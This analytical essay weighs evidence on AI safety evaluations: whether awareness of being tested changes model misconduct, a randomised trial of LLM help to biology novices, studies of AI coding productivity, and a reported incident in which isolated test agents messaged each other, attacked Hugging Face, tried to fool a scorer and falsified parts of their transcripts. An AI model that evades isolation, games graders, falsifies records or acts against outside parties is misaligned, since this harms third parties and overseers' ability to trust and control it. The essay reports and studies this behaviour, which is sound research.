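The confidence intervals for the share in the first row include zero. An experiment on another benchmark also suggests that stated awareness has little effect on refusal in this model. When Feng and colleagues intervened on only 1,000 neurons, the model remarked on being tested much less often but refused about as often as before.

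The share is small partly because deleting such remarks can't affect answers that never contained them. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in over 80% of its honeypots, so the 4–10% may not apply there. The middle row is only an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness, because it also includes the effect of any other disturbance. To detect unstated awareness, Feng and colleagues trained a probe to recognise texts about testing. Before the model had written any reasoning, the intervention lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while the same intervention on random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop may not be specific to the chosen neurons.

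Anthropic recognised in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its vectors might combine awareness with good behaviour, but considered this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' labels refer to ethics. Feng and colleagues' result weakens that argument, because only 3 of the 147 sentences they used to find the neurons in QwQ-32B contained explicit refusals, yet the neurons still overlapped with refusal. The result comes from one model and concerns harmful requests, so it doesn't show that half of the rise in Sonnet 4.5's misconduct was a direct effect. It is more relevant to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, where steering mainly affected cooperation with misuse.

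Testers can avoid the side effects of steering by making the scenario more realistic instead of changing the model's activations directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably distinguish these scenarios from real deployment. But a more realistic scenario may also be more or less tempting than an artificial one, so a difference in how models behave in the two may not come from awareness of being tested.

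### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Recognising a test could also make a model misbehave. Psychologists use the term demand characteristics for cues that let participants guess what the researcher expects of them. A honeypot in which the agent is threatened, has a tempting shortcut and goes unmonitored for an hour contains many such cues. A model may treat it as a story in which the agent is supposed to misbehave, or as a request to demonstrate scheming, and comply. A high scheming score would then reflect the model doing what the researchers seemed to want, and the same model might not scheme in real work.

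If models misbehave in tests to please researchers, suppressing their awareness of being tested should reduce misconduct, and some results fit this. In Anthropic's experiments on Opus 4.5, suppressing a few of the vectors made the model more aligned. In GLM-5, steering with a single vector could make the model mention testing less often and also reduce misconduct in the answers that didn't mention it. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering awareness increased compliance with harmful requests in some models and decreased it in others. But steering can also raise or lower misconduct directly, without acting through awareness, so none of these results establishes that the models were trying to please researchers.

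A model's beliefs about what a test is for and who will grade it may matter as much as whether it recognises the test. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human one. Steering towards the automated grader made a model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, and steering towards the human grader made it more aligned. In a blackmail scenario, steering towards the automated grader slightly improved alignment, and steering towards the human grader had no effect. The AISI team also tried vectors meant to change GLM-5's beliefs about the purpose of a test, and Smith reports that these may work at least as well as vectors meant to hide the test.

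Sonnet 4.5 is a counterexample, since it rarely misbehaved when it mentioned a test. Awareness of being tested may reduce misconduct in one model and increase it in another, or do both in the same model in different scenarios. If awareness lowers misconduct by 6 points in half of a benchmark's scenarios and raises it by 6 in the rest, suppressing awareness would leave the average score unchanged, so a near-zero average effect doesn't show that awareness is harmless. A more direct test would keep the scenario fixed and vary only the result the researchers seem to want. If misconduct rose when they seemed to want it and fell when they seemed to want good behavior, that would be strong evidence of compliance.

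### Suspecting a test and suspecting a user

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic suggests another reason why steering made Opus 4.6 more cooperative with misuse. Wondering whether a request is a test may just be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it may do the same with real users. A request with an implausible cover story looks like both a test and an attempt to trick the model. Bowne-Anderson describes an example from the Mythos Preview card in which the model refused a request about a darknet marketplace, and Anthropic used a tool to translate its activations during the refusal into words. The output included references to both an adversarial safety evaluation and growing manipulation by the user.

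Two details from the earlier cards support this reading. One of the most effective vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 audits was a feature for fake or suspicious content, and a model without that feature would probably be worse at spotting fraud in any setting. Anthropic also suspects that Opus 4.5 became more aware of tests partly because its training encouraged it to think about the motives behind a prompt.

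If Anthropic is right, awareness is part of the disposition the safety test is meant to measure. Suppressing it by steering would then make the deployed model look less safe than it is, much as controlling for medical knowledge would in a test of whether a model warns patients about dangerous drugs. Mowshowitz remarks that the hypothesis should not be hard to test. Researchers could look for the same suspicion when real users attempt misuse. If the model is suspicious of them too and refuses as a result, the unsteered score may be the better guide. If it is much less suspicious of real users, it may help them more often than it did in the unsteered test.

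## Trials with people and records from real use

Researchers use steering experiments to infer from a model's internal state how it would behave outside a test. They can also directly measure the outcome that a score stands for. Biosecurity experts, for example, worry about high scores on biology benchmarks because a model that knows a lot of biology might help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Measuring how much it helps requires an experiment with untrained people.

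### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff set goals but gave no technical instruction.

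The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

An independent statistician assigned people to the groups at random, so talent, motivation, prior knowledge and unmeasured traits differ between the groups only by chance. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the assignment, so the course can't explain a difference either. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The participants knew their own group, since no placebo chatbot exists that could have hidden it. The trial therefore isolates the effect of being given the models, including any resulting change in confidence or effort.

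With nine successes in total, the main result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates almost identical. The ratio of the rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

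The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025), but attendance came after random assignment, so the regular attenders in the two groups may not be comparable. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

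After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers fitted an unplanned statistical model to data from all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but its upper end makes a threefold improvement on a typical task unlikely for these models and these users.

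Leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks when the trial began. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences, and participants with access to the models requested the right materials no more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

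The trial can't show how well benchmark scores predict this kind of help, because participants chose freely among models that all scored well. To test that, researchers would need to give several groups models with different scores and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better.

For the same reason, the result is little evidence about the models of 2026. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may have become better at using them. The higher benchmark scores of later models can't settle the matter, because the link between those scores and practical help is itself in doubt. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

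### Threats that remain after randomisation

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, economics and psychology to trials of this type. Several of the threats it lists arise after random assignment, such as people in the control group using AI anyway. If a fifth of them did so and benefited as much as the treatment group, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth. In the biology trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions, but others may have used it without admitting it.

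Participants can also share what they learn from a model with colleagues in the control group. The guidelines recommend assigning whole teams or classes at random where this is likely. Hong and colleagues kept their groups in separate rooms and blocked messaging services.

Models can change during a trial, so the guidelines advise researchers to fix the version. That keeps the treatment well defined, but a long trial will then produce a precise result for an outdated model. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, which is closer to how people use AI but makes the treatment harder to define.

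*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of P < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but for a given number of participants it also makes a trial more likely to miss a real effect. When the question is whether a model helps people make viruses, missing the effect may be the worse mistake. The guidelines also call for effect sizes and intervals, which are more useful here than any threshold.

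The framework also includes a template for claims, which is a good test of whether a conclusion goes too far. For the biology trial, the claim would be roughly that, among novices in this laboratory, access to mid-2025 language models multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks over eight weeks by an estimated 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. The claim that AI doesn't help novices do biology would not fit the template, because it omits the period, the models and the uncertainty. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow it are more reliable.

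### Code written and software released

Software companies can count far more outcomes than a laboratory with nine successes, but they rarely assign tools at random. Two large studies from 2026 used different substitutes for a randomised control group and counted different outcomes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

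That comparison counts the effects of everything else that changed at the company as effects of AI. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. This gives a gain of about 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and most of the rest of the gain came as use accumulated.

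The comparison works if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Flat output before adoption supports this assumption, and developers who never adopted the tools faced the same target. But an ambitious developer may have started using AI and working differently in the same month. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. The average gain after adoption was 42% in the simplest version and 14–18% in two versions whose only controls were developers who had not yet adopted AI. Neither of the two lower estimates reached the usual level of statistical significance.

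A target gives developers a reason to raise the count without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, pull requests merged in 2026 had passed a different check from those merged in 2024. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not detect code that is merely harder to maintain.

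In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software closer to the point where it reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. They chose comparison developers from the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same period may have been using AI privately. The table shows the estimated increases for two kinds of tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

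| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autonomous agents added another 34% to commits. Together, the three kinds of tool raised commits by about 180%, while releases rose by about 30%. But Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because they can't release software directly. For the tools that both figures cover, commits rose by about 140% and releases by about 30%, which is still a large gap. The percentages are also averages over individual developers, and the least active ones gained most, so total commits will have risen by less than 180%.

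Demirer and colleagues checked their method with two negative controls. Subscribing to GitHub Pro, a paid service without AI features, had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Because Docker may make developers more productive, the researchers treat the 23% as an upper limit on how much the method exaggerates. That is small compared with the 109% rise in commits, but if the method exaggerated the rise in releases by as much, it could account for the whole 20% rise from agents.

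They explain the gap between commits and releases by human work that AI has not sped up, such as reviewing and testing. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI made the earlier output unlimited and human effort stayed the same, the output of the next stage would grow by a factor of

(1 − *θ*)<sup>*σ*/(*σ* − 1)</sup>.

*θ* is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily that earlier output can replace human effort. With *σ* at its estimated value of 0.25 and *θ* at 0.5, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

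The falling percentages fit this account but don't prove it. AI tools may write longer code for the same function or commit more often, in which case lines and commits would overstate how much was done even without a human bottleneck. The falling share of human review in He and colleagues' company is more direct evidence of a bottleneck, since pull requests there tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

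The studies also disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit better models, because the output of early Claude Code users rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. But those users had also gained months of practice by then, so the timing is at most weak evidence that better models caused the rise. Another study, by He and colleagues, also tried to measure the effect of model releases, and included a fake release in a month when no model came out. The fake release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that their data couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use.

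Neither study measured how valuable the software was. Demirer and colleagues came closest, finding that the number of new apps across four marketplaces rose overall but their total use in the first three months didn't. The first study offers some encouragement to a company that wants more code merged, but neither study gives it as much reason to expect more customers.

### Agents that reached outside systems

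Safety scores are proxies for outcomes that nobody would deliberately cause in a trial, so some of the evidence about them has to come from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' messages and more than a thousand transcripts.

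OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark, as did the agent that tried to get into AISI's systems.

METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to generate the answers themselves, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents' written reasoning may be an unreliable guide to their motives, as it is in other cases of cheating, but here their actions also support METR's conclusion, because they already had the answers and so had little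 reason to steal them.

METR had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also learned to disguise their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages, which is a problem for any audit that treats transcripts as a true record.

A single incident can refute a claim that something never happens. A model that does nothing wrong in 100 test scenarios could still have a true misconduct rate as high as about 3%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, which such a test would very likely miss, 30,000 runs would produce about 30 cases. If agents can communicate, one that misbehaves can also draw in others that would have done nothing wrong alone. A test that runs each agent separately can't measure this effect, however many scenarios it includes.

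An incident can also show that a score covers less than people assumed. In this case, no user asked the agents to attack an outside company, so a model could refuse nearly all harmful requests from users and still take part in such an attack. The agents knew they were in a test, but this did not restrain them, and some joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. It would also be wrong to infer from the incident that they would attack a company while doing ordinary work for a customer, where they would have no scorer to fool and would usually have a task that can be done.

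The incident can't establish how often agents attack. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that exchanged messages, the only agents METR's analysis covered, but they would be a few per cent at most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They also influenced one another, so their attacks are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

Lists of incidents have the same problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, fabricating results or doing something the user didn't want. The rate would be about 1 in 2,300 if those cases came from 100,000 runs, but about 1 in 2.3 million if they came from 100 million. Nobody outside the companies knows how many runs passed without trouble, or how many incidents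 went unnoticed. A developer with a longer list may have less safe models, more users or better monitoring, or may be more willing to publish.

For the same reason, a list of incidents can't show whether models with better safety scores cause fewer incidents. Developers would have to publish the number of runs for each model, including runs without incidents, along with the kind of task and the monitoring used. To find the cause of an incident, investigators would also need to repeat it with one thing changed, for instance by giving the same agents tasks they could solve honestly. METR is asking for outside experts to have the access this would require, including permission to run the models involved.
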